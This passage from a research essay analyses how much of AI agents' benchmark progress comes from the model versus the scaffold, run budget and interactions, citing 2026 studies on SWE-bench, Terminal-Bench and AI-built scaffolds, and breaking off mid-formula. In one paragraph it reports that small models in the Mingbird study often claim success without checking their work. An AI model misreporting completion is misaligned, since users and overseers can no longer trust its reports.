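The tasks, scaffolds and time limit are the same in both rows. The model's share falls because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are almost equally good, averaging 96.2% and 97.1%. The differences in the second row are so small that much of the variation is probably luck. Adding a very poor scaffold would make scaffolds look important.

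Comparisons between similar models therefore tend to make the scaffold look decisive. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports that moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another added 11.0 points on a benchmark of scientific problems, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points, but one of those changes was between HY4 and its sibling HY4 Flash. Comparing HY4 with a model from 2023 would presumably have shown a much larger effect from the model.

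*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 systems submitted to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between October 2023 and September 2026. The model accounts for 53% of the variation in ability across these systems, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the data give little basis for separating the model's effect from the scaffold's.

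Bulut then kept only the 35 runs in which every model was tested in several scaffolds and every scaffold was tested with several models. Here the model's share is 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%, though the interval for the scaffold still runs from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the overlap is much better, the model's share is 88%, the scaffold's 8% and the pairing's 4%.

Across models this varied, the choice of model clearly matters more for success than the choice of scaffold. Changing the scaffold can still matter, even though scaffolds account for a low share of the variance. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 26% in one company's agent and 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. A buyer choosing between two similar models may gain more by changing the scaffold than by changing the model. For such decisions, the gain from a particular switch, with its uncertainty interval,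 is more useful than a share of variance.

### Comparisons at one date

These studies can show how much a score might change with a different scaffold, whether the ranking of models would stay the same, and when a cheaper system performs as well. They can't show how fast scaffolds are improving, because they compare scaffolds available at about the same time.

Differences between scaffolds can even shrink as scaffolds contribute more. Suppose that a new feature adds $g$ points to any scaffold that has it, and that a share $f$ of scaffolds have adopted it. If the scaffolds are otherwise equal, the average gain is $fg$, while the standard deviation between them is $g\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. For a feature worth 20 points:

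| Scaffolds with the feature | Average gain | Standard deviation between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 18 points | 6 points |
| 100% | 20 points | 0 points |

Suppose a feature improves every scaffold that adopts it by the same amount. The resulting differences between scaffolds are as large at 10% adoption as at 90%, though the average gain is nine times as large at 90%. Once every scaffold has the feature, comparing them shows no effect from it. The small differences between today's coding scaffolds could therefore mean that scaffolds add little, or that their developers have all adopted the same useful ideas.

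A leaderboard that covers several years doesn't by itself separate gains from models and gains from scaffolds. Newer models usually arrive with newer scaffolds, and, as Bulut notes, teams choose the two together, so the estimates aren't causal. Gundlach and colleagues say that HAL has too little data over time to measure improvement in scaffolds. They compare a hundredfold saving with two years of progress, but that saving comes from a single switch of scaffold, which a user can make only once.

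On a chart of AI progress, the gap between scaffolds at one date mainly shows how uncertain each point is. A better scaffold that added the same amount to every point would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the scaffold adds more to some points than to others, and measuring that requires running models from different dates in both old and new scaffolds.

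## How can a gain be divided between model and scaffold?

The smallest experiment that could divide a gain runs an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold. Suppose it gives these success rates, which are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

Upgrading both the model and the scaffold raises the system's score from 30% to 75%, a gain of 45 percentage points. If the model changes first, it adds 15 points and the scaffold then adds 30. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 10 points and the model then adds 35. The scaffold's share is therefore 30 points or 10, depending only on which upgrade the evaluator counts first.

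The answers differ because of the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the new model and the new scaffold are combined. With $B(M,H)$ again standing for the score, and subscripts 0 for old and 1 for new, it is

$$I = B(M_1,H_1)-B(M_1,H_0)-B(M_0,H_1)+B(M_0,H_0) = 75-45-40+30 = 20.$$

Whichever upgrade comes second is credited with all 20 points of the interaction. The Shapley method, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's joint earnings, averages each upgrade's gain over every possible order. It gives the scaffold $(10+30)/2 = 20$ points and the model $(15+35)/2 = 25$. These add up to the total gain and don't depend on which upgrade is counted first. But the method splits the interaction equally, and nothing in the four scores shows that half of it belongs to the scaffold. Adding the run budget as a third factor would require eight configurations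 and an average over six orders.

For many decisions, the scaffold's gain with a particular model is more useful than the average. A company that already has the new model would gain 30 points from the new scaffold, while one that has to keep the old model would gain 10.

Some interactions are artefacts of the percentage scale, which cannot exceed 100%. If a system starts at 50% and each upgrade alone takes it to 80%, adding the two gains would give 110%. Evaluators often avoid this by using log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. On that scale each upgrade adds 1.39, so both together give 2.77, or 94%. If the system with both upgrades did score 94%, the interaction would be −16 in percentage points but zero in log-odds.

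In the first example, the interaction remains when gains are measured in log-odds. The new model alone adds 0.65, the new scaffold alone adds 0.44, and both together add 1.95, so the interaction is 0.86. Without it, the combined system would have reached 56% instead of 75%. Averaging over the two orders in which the model and scaffold can be added gives the scaffold 0.87 and the model 1.08, almost the same split as before.

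Interactions also appear in real scores. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives each model's scores in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a terminal, and in OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
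| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 0.60 |

The full GPT-5.4 model leads nano, its smallest version, by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 in Codex. Each score is based on 731 tasks, so chance would rarely produce such a large difference between the two leads. On either scale, how much better the full model is than nano depends on the scaffold.

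### Converting a gain into training compute

Percentage-point gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers measure the score of a model trained with computation $F$, both without the technique and with it. They then estimate $F'$, the training computation at which a model without the technique would match the higher score. The gain is $F'/F$.

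One example is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, tests the code it produces and feeds reflections on failures back to the model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much computation to train, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS could go eight levels deep, with five candidates at each level and two model calls per candidate, so it also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

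Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and extra training data. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. These findings were useful in 2023 because most forecasts then considered only training runs. Forecasters have since used similar figures as growth rates. For instance, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such techniques add a threefold efficiency gain each year.

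Expressing a gain as an equivalent increase in training computation works less well for scaffolds than for most other techniques. If a bare model can't do a task at all, no increase in training computation is equivalent to adding the scaffold, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agents. By this measure, GPT-5's jump from zero on document sets too large for its context would be an infinite gain. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but in 2023 there was little data for that.

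Where an estimate exists, it may depend on a long extrapolation. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5. LATS scored 39 points above ReAct, a simpler scaffold. If every 15 points takes ten times the training computation, 39 points takes $10^{39/15} \approx 400$ times as much. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain, since the extrapolation is based on only two data points.

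The gain can also change with the size of the model. Suppose a bare model's score is $b + k\log_{10}F$, and a scaffold adds $s$ points and also raises the slope from $k$ to $k+d$. Then

$$\log_{10}\frac{F'}{F} = \frac{s + d\,\log_{10}F}{k}.$$

When $d = 0$, the gain is the same for every model. When $s$, $d$ and $k$ all equal 10, the same scaffold gives a tenfold gain at $F = 1$ and a thousandfold gain at $F = 100$. An equally reasonable definition of the gain, the computation saved at an equal score, gives about 3.2-fold at $F = 1$ rather than tenfold. Ho and colleagues raise the same possibility for training algorithms but leave it for future work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of training computation, so any single multiplier comes with the reference size at which it was measured.

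The estimates are also biased, mostly upwards. Inventors of a technique tend to publish the benchmarks where it does best, and some of the large models used for comparison had too little training data for their size, which made extra computation look less valuable than it was.

Training computation has recently become a poor measure of progress. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into later training of a smaller model, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. "Ten times more training" therefore means little unless the kind of training is specified. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times more pretraining computation to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three science and mathematics tests. But o1 also writes far more before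 it answers, so that estimate combines the effects of a change in training and a change in run budget. Run budget also confounds the LATS result, and a fairer baseline would have given the plain prompt 80 calls per problem as well.

### A precedent from computing

Engineers have divided progress before by measuring a whole device and its parts separately. In *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, Magee (2010) asked how much of the progress in computers came from better materials and manufacturing processes.

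From 1965 to 2005, calculations per second per dollar grew by about 50% a year, and the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 42% a year. Magee divided the second rate by the first and credited chips with $42/50$, or 84%, of the progress. Some of the chip gains came from cleverer device design rather than from materials. Gordon Moore attributed about four doublings to design, all before 1973, and Magee counted these as 8% a year. That leaves $34/50$, slightly over two thirds, for materials and processes.

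The subtraction is rough, but a more careful calculation gives a similar result. If the percentages are ordinary annual growth rates, they compound, so subtracting logarithms is more accurate. Four doublings over 40 years are a logarithmic growth rate of 0.069 a year, and the share for materials becomes $(\ln 1.42 - 0.069)/\ln 1.50 \approx 69\%$.

The assumption that each extra transistor translates directly into computing power is harder to check. More transistors helped partly because designers of processors and software found uses for them, and Magee's method attributes that joint effect to the chip. The method also requires a good metric at the lower level. Magee's 2009 working paper estimates that materials may account for 80% or more of the progress in energy storage, but calls this speculative because nobody had collected data on battery materials equivalent to Moore's law.

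For AI agents, the lower-level metric could be a fixed-scaffold series and the whole-device metric a best-system series. In the invented example, the first rises by 15 points and the second by 45, so this method credits the model with a third of the gain and the scaffold with two thirds. Counting the model first gives the same split. The remaining 30 points include the scaffold's own effect, the whole interaction between model and scaffold, and any change in run budget, so they don't measure the scaffold's contribution alone.

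### Experiments that permit attribution

Running every model in every scaffold is the cleanest design. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two of each, with the task order, environment, grading, model settings and stopping rules held constant. How the evaluator accesses the model needs to stay constant too. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that the developer MiniMax reported scores on a customer-service benchmark that differed by 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and a standard one.

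Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each pairing twice. The minimal scaffold could not retry or shorten its history. The improved scaffold could do both, and the full scaffold also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
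| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Like the earlier shares of variance, that ratio depends on the sample. This sample had three closely matched models, and one of its scaffolds was built without basic features.

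They also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. These reversals are sensitive to small changes in the results. Two more successes in 200 attempts for GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold would have put it ahead of Kimi K2.6 in every scaffold and removed two of the six reversals.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely because the formula combines four scores, each with its own error. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, which is about right for 500 tasks at a 50% success rate, the interaction has a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval of almost 9 points either way. For 100 tasks, the interval is about 20 points either way. Using the same tasks in every cell and repeating runs both narrow the interval, but a small grid will still miss most interactions of ordinary size.

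A full grid of models and scaffolds also grows quickly, and public data rarely fill it. A design that needs far fewer runs keeps one old scaffold and one old model as anchors. The evaluator tests each new model in the old scaffold, and the old model in each new scaffold. An open-weight model is the safer anchor because its developer can't withdraw it. Together with the best-system series, these runs fill all four cells of the two-by-two table at each date.

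Anchors can become outdated, though. A new model may rely on tools that the old scaffold lacks, in which case a low score reflects poor compatibility. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The old model can also score low for this reason if its context window is too short for the new scaffold's instructions.

### Splicing two series

An evaluator eventually has to replace the anchor, and price statisticians face the same problem. Suppose a shop replaces a \$400 washing machine with a \$500 one, and sells both during March. A statistician can treat the \$100 difference as a difference in quality. The price index then uses the old machine's price changes up to March and the new machine's afterwards, so it doesn't record the switch as a 25% price rise.

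For AI systems, the overlap consists of models that the evaluator runs in both scaffolds. Suppose a model scores 60% in the old scaffold and 72% in the new one, and a later model, tested only in the new one, scores 80%. A chart that switched scaffolds without adjusting the scores would go from 60% to 80%. The first model's odds of success are 1.5 in the old scaffold and $0.72/0.28 \approx 2.57$ in the new one, so the new scaffold multiplies the odds by about 1.71. Dividing the later model's odds of 4 by this factor gives about 2.33, which corresponds to a score of 70%. The spliced series goes from 60% to 70%, and the evaluator records the factor of 1.71 separately as the scaffold's contribution.

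This works only if the scaffold helps every model about equally. If a hypothetical later model scored 60% in Codex, CAIS's figures would put its Terminus-2 score at 56% with GPT-5.4 as the linking model, 48% with mini and 45% with nano. An evaluator should therefore use several linking models and publish the spread of the factors. If the spread is wide, no splice is reliable and it is better to start a new series. Errors also build up along a chain of splices. Four splices, each with an independent standard error of 3 points, give the chain a standard error of 6 points.

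On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, task environments and token limits, according to the changelog in its *SWE-bench Verified*. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch labelled the new setup version 2.0.0, and its default chart shows only results from that version onwards.

Epoch started a new series instead of joining the new scores to the old ones. That was probably right for readers who want to compare current models, because a chart mixing the two versions would have shown a jump in February that no new model had caused. The retested models provide an overlap for anyone who wants to join the two series, but three things changed at once, so the rise in their scores can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Separating the effects would have required testing all eight combinations of the three changes, or at least running each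 change alone.

Epoch AI handles a replaced test somewhat differently in its Capabilities Index. It treats the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as separate benchmarks, and if a model has scores on both, it counts only the new one. The index therefore compares the two versions indirectly, using models' results on other tests.

The benchmark was also becoming less useful. Eleven days after Epoch's upgrade, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in training data. A splice can't remove the effect of contamination, which would look like progress in models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) records that by September the best score was 97% and the evaluation company had stopped running new models on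 the benchmark.

### Which scaffold should a public evaluation use?

Many public evaluators each use one scaffold for every model. CAIS uses Terminus-2, and Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a "Bash Only" leaderboard, for which the developers of SWE-bench test all models in their own small scaffold. Epoch's default scaffold is a simple loop with a terminal and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch chose those tools because their public specifications had lasted through several generations of models, which makes them sensible choices for a fixed reference.

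Testing models in a common scaffold is cheap and easy to repeat, but the choice of scaffold can affect which model scores higher. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the scores their developers reported, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%.

Developers usually report results from a setup they chose. This can be closer to what customers will use, and it avoids penalising a model for unfamiliar tools, but it also lets the developer adjust the scaffold until the benchmark score looks good. Such adjustments could raise a score considerably, since Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Since February 2026, Epoch has included some runs in Claude Code and Codex alongside those in its common loop, so both kinds of result are at least available in one place.

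METR comes closer to using the best of several scaffolds for each model. For tests of dangerous abilities, this seems clearly better than using a common scaffold, since someone misusing a model would not stay with a weak scaffold. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available techniques in such tests, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety margin for later improvements.

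Taking the best of several scores also introduces an upward bias. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. With ten scaffolds, it will be about 4.6 points too high. An evaluator who tries more scaffolds on newer models would therefore make the trend look steeper than it is. METR avoids most of this bias by using a separate practice set.

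A common scaffold with occasional, well-documented splices is the best of these options for charting progress in models. It is the wrong choice for charting the frontier of what AI can do, which should be measured with the best available system. An evaluator who can afford only one series has to decide which of the two to track.

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed that every agent benchmark submission include a "harness card". The card would describe how the scaffold runs, builds the prompt, handles retries and checks results, as well as which tools it has, what it logs, and which actions need permission. Comparisons between models would be valid only if all the models used the same specified scaffold, or if the evaluator varied the scaffold deliberately and reported the effect.

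They answer the objection that separating model from scaffold is artificial because a deployed agent always includes both. They reply that a buyer can judge the whole agent, but a leaderboard that ranks models is supposed to compare only the models. This is convincing, and it doesn't depend on their more ambitious thesis that scaffolds often matter more than models. A scaffold effect of ten points is enough to make a ranking unreliable, even where the model matters far more overall.

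However, disclosure alone can't divide a gain between model and scaffold, because two complete cards would show a reader that the scaffolds differed but not how many points the difference accounted for. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a card may not stop a developer from picking the scaffold that makes its model look best. A more modest benefit of cards is that they help readers check published results. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, it got 54.7%, 3 points below the figure OpenAI had reported. Chance or an undisclosed setting could explain a difference of that size, and a card would make it much easier to find out which.

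## Do scaffold gains last as models improve?

A scaffold that raises the best current model's score by 10 points may add nothing to next year's model, because the new model may already do without help what the scaffold made the old one do. It may also add 10 points or more.

As models improve, the gap between their scores in a plain scaffold and in a better one could shrink (*absorption*), stay the same (*constant advantage*) or grow (*compounding*). Suppose the time horizon in a plain scaffold is one hour and doubles every year, and a better scaffold at first doubles it again. With invented numbers, the three cases might look like this:

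| Year | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold: absorption | Better scaffold: constant advantage | Better scaffold: compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4.8 hours | 8 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 3 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 31 hours |

Under absorption, the scaffold gives its users a temporary lead, and their line rises more slowly than the line for the plain scaffold. Under a constant advantage, they stay one year ahead, and the two lines have the same slope. Under compounding, their growth rate is higher, here 2.5-fold a year instead of 2-fold, so a forecast based on the plain scaffold falls further behind their results every year.

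Gains from scaffolds and models could compound because better models get more out of a given scaffold, or because they build better scaffolds. A model could be excellent at building scaffolds but gain little from using one.

### The narrowing range on SWE-bench Verified

Published scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest that newer models have absorbed gains that once came from scaffolds. In results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% across three. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, solved 384 of the 500 problems, and OpenHands, a much larger scaffold, solved 388.

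The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one early entry, from the SWE-agent scaffold in June 2024, which sets the bottom of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet range. The other five scaffolds scored between 49.0% and 53.6%, a range of 4.6 points, almost the same as the 4.4 points for Opus. The early entry also predates the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that at least some of the others used, so part of the 20-point range may come from the difference between model versions.

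The Opus range also mixes two models. The 73.2% is from Opus 4, and the two higher scores are from Opus 4.5. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 5.6 points less than in the fuller scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, by 0.8 points with extended thinking and by 3.2 with a medium setting. Guo and colleagues warn that the scores come from many sources, with different reasoning settings and retry limits.

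Comparing the same scaffolds across models is fairer. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. Another scaffold, listed as "Tools", led by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.

### Absorption or a ceiling?

Gains can shrink like this even when models absorb nothing. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the gain from a new scaffold as

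$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q,$$

where $p$ is the success rate in the old scaffold, $r$ is the share of its failures that the new scaffold rescues, and $q$ is the share of its successes that the new scaffold spoils. If $r$ is 20% and $q$ is 2%, the gain is 9 points at $p = 50\%$, 2.4 points at 80% and −0.9 points at 95%. The scaffold rescues and spoils the same shares throughout, but a better model leaves it fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil.

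Dividing the gain by the old scaffold's failure rate partly corrects for the ceiling effect. OpenHands cut mini-SWE-agent's failures by 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 16% with Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the decline seems real. For "Tools", the reductions were 22%, 21% and 17%, so most of the decline in its lead seems to have been a ceiling effect.

Hu and colleagues also ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a difference of only ten tasks, so it could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped some of the middle ones more, and added only 0.6 points to the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model solved only about a third of the tasks in either scaffold,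 so a ceiling on scores can't explain its small gain. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs some skill to use a complex scaffold, but that a more skilled model can solve many of the tasks without one.

Wang and Huang (2026) also describe absorption in *Mingbird*, which presents a scaffold for small models that run on a laptop. These models often stop with files missing or report success without checking, so Mingbird runs its own checks and rejects false claims of completion. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 with Mingbird and 0.27 with the best rival scaffold. Wang and Huang argue that larger models handle most of this control themselves.

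Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic made the scaffold reset the context. When Anthropic ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the assumption that the model needed these resets no longer held.

Models probably learn to carry out simple scaffold routines themselves before complex ones. Gai and colleagues trained small models to imitate a full search, but the models never matched its performance. They did better at imitating a simpler scaffold that deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error and tried again. A model the same size as the one used in that scaffold matched the scaffold's performance on familiar bracket problems, but did not fully match it on unfamiliar ones.

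Developers can also replace scaffold features that models no longer need with new ones. The gain from each feature may then fade while the best available scaffold keeps its advantage over the model alone.

Another argument is that METR's extensive work tuning scaffolds on its own tasks achieved little compared with what AI companies' better training delivered in six months. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in six months, so a scaffold would have to nearly double it to match that. This is a good reason to expect models to drive most of the trend on METR's tasks, but it isn't evidence that newer models absorb scaffold gains. A small gain can be permanent, and people who wait for the new model can still run it in the better scaffold.

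### Thirty-five releases with one model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, to see whether scaffolds themselves are getting better. Every release ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard). They ran each task twice with a 10-minute limit, for 3,500 runs in total, and recorded success, token use and tool calls.

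The success rate stayed flat across releases, averaging 30.5% and ranging from 23% to 39%, with the peak in one of the earliest releases. The rank correlation between release order and success was 0.21 ($p = 0.23$). But token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. Later releases sent longer instructions and tool descriptions and took 18% more turns. One day's release raised token use by 52% and left the success rate at 26%.

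Much of the variation in success rates between releases is probably chance. The two runs of a task disagreed about 12% of the time, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.5 points for each release. With that error, 35 equally good releases would typically show a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst, compared with the 16 observed. By a similar rough calculation, the study could have missed a steady rise of 4 or 5 points over the series.

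The time limit may also have hurt the later releases, which did more work per task, and those releases may suit newer Qwen models better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that active scaffold development steadily improves success, since here it mostly raised costs.

### Tasks on which stronger models gain more

Hu and colleagues found the opposite of absorption on two other benchmarks. In ProgramBench, a system must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, and in GitTaskBench, it must complete practical jobs using existing code. On both, only the more capable models did reliably better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 in mini-SWE-agent and 52.5 in OpenCode. The same switch added only 0.6 points on SWE-bench Pro.

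They then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Separate model calls for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Shortening the history lowered the two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it dropped requirements that the model needed later.

Training may explain why scaffold gains differ between tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, so the models may have learned the routine for fixing bugs. They have probably had less practice at writing a large program from scratch. If developers start training for that as well, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench could shrink too. The apparent compounding in 2026 would then be an early stage of absorption. The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro fit that pattern,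 since the gain rose and then fell.

### Scaffolds that AI designs

Gains could also compound if each generation of models builds better scaffolds than the last. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a scaffold to improve with a limited number of trial runs, then scoring the revised scaffold on hidden tasks. It compared five Claude Opus releases and five GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026. Later releases nearly always made larger improvements, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between release order and gain.

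But the gains depended heavily on the starting scaffold. The table shows the average gain across five newer models, as a share of the remaining possible improvement.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Share of remaining improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0% | 31% |
| GAIA | 47.5% | 16% |
| GAIA | 59.6% | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.1% | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 38.0% | 2% |

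These shares already account for the lower headroom, so improving a scaffold seems to get harder as the scaffold gets better. Gains would compound only if models got better at building scaffolds faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find. The improved scaffolds also kept only part of their gains with other models, except on GAIA, where the original scaffold didn't work at all.

Models may even be absorbing the methods people devised for improving agents. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) reports that, on all five benchmarks, coding agents with no guidance beyond a target agent, training examples and a budget beat the strongest published method for optimising an agent's skills.

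An automatic search can also fit a scaffold too closely to the test tasks. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used a coding agent to search for scaffolds, and the scaffold it found beat a leading hand-built one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Xia and colleagues point out that the search had used the same tasks as the test. When they ran the same search method on one set of tasks and tested the resulting scaffold on another, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%.

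TransHarness (Xia and colleagues, released December 2026) tries to avoid this. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and turns the difference into a reminder for similar situations, such as to recheck the requirements after the tests pass. It discards reminders that would appear in nearly every run, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. Xia and colleagues drew the reminders from 300 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, then tested them on two other benchmarks with three models, each in a light scaffold and in its developer's own scaffold.

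All twelve scores rose with TransHarness, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Any one of these gains could be luck. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 3.2 points on one benchmark, about 44 attempts changed from failing to passing and about 33 changed from passing to failing. Luck is a much weaker explanation for gains in all twelve scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in DeepSeek's own scaffold, so even a mature scaffold had room for improvement. The experiment covers only one generation of models, and the next may not need the reminders.

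Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, separate the model that builds a scaffold from the model that runs in it. They had various models build scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold, averaged 76% across 57 scaffolds, and reached 91% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold. When Claude Opus 4.7 built the scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 71% at Opus's lowest reasoning effort setting to 86% at its highest.

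The stronger model gained less from the scaffolds. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11 and its average score fell on two of the four tests. So when a new model both builds the scaffold and runs in it, the gain grows if the model is a better builder but shrinks if it is already better at the task. Some gains were also specific to the test. On one set of questions, the best scaffolds scored 100% by replacing much of the model's reasoning with fixed rules.

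### Training a model in its own scaffold

Developers can also change the model to fit the scaffold. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, started with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in mini-SWE-agent. The model studied its own failures and proposed six changes to the scaffold, and they kept the version that scored best. They then trained the model in that scaffold by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and repeated the cycle once. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

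| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| New scaffold | 64.5% | 69.5% |

The scaffold added 3.5 points to the original model's score and 5.1 to the trained model's. The 1.6-point difference is weak evidence that the gains from scaffolding and training compound, since scores varied by about a point between runs.

Another comparison gives clearer evidence that the model adapted to its scaffold. Wei and colleagues trained one model only in the original scaffold. It scored 67.5% there, 3.1 points more than the model they had trained in the new scaffold. After its first round of training, the jointly trained model scored 67.8% in the new scaffold but 61.7% in the original, hardly better than before training.

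Some developers reportedly already train models for particular scaffolds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues give Claude and Qwen as examples. A scaffold's advantage could then seem to grow on a chart only because the developer began training the model with that scaffold.

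## How does the run budget change the level and slope of a trend?

Every evaluator has to stop a run at some point. If the limit is 2 million tokens, a task that the agent would have finished at 3 million counts as a failure. The limit affects how capable a system looks and can affect how fast successive systems seem to improve.

### One score is a point on a curve

Suppose an evaluator lets every run go on for a long time and notes the token count $\kappa_i$ at which run $i$ first succeeds. The success rate at any smaller budget $n$ is then

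$$S(n) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } \kappa_i \le n}{\text{number of runs}},$$

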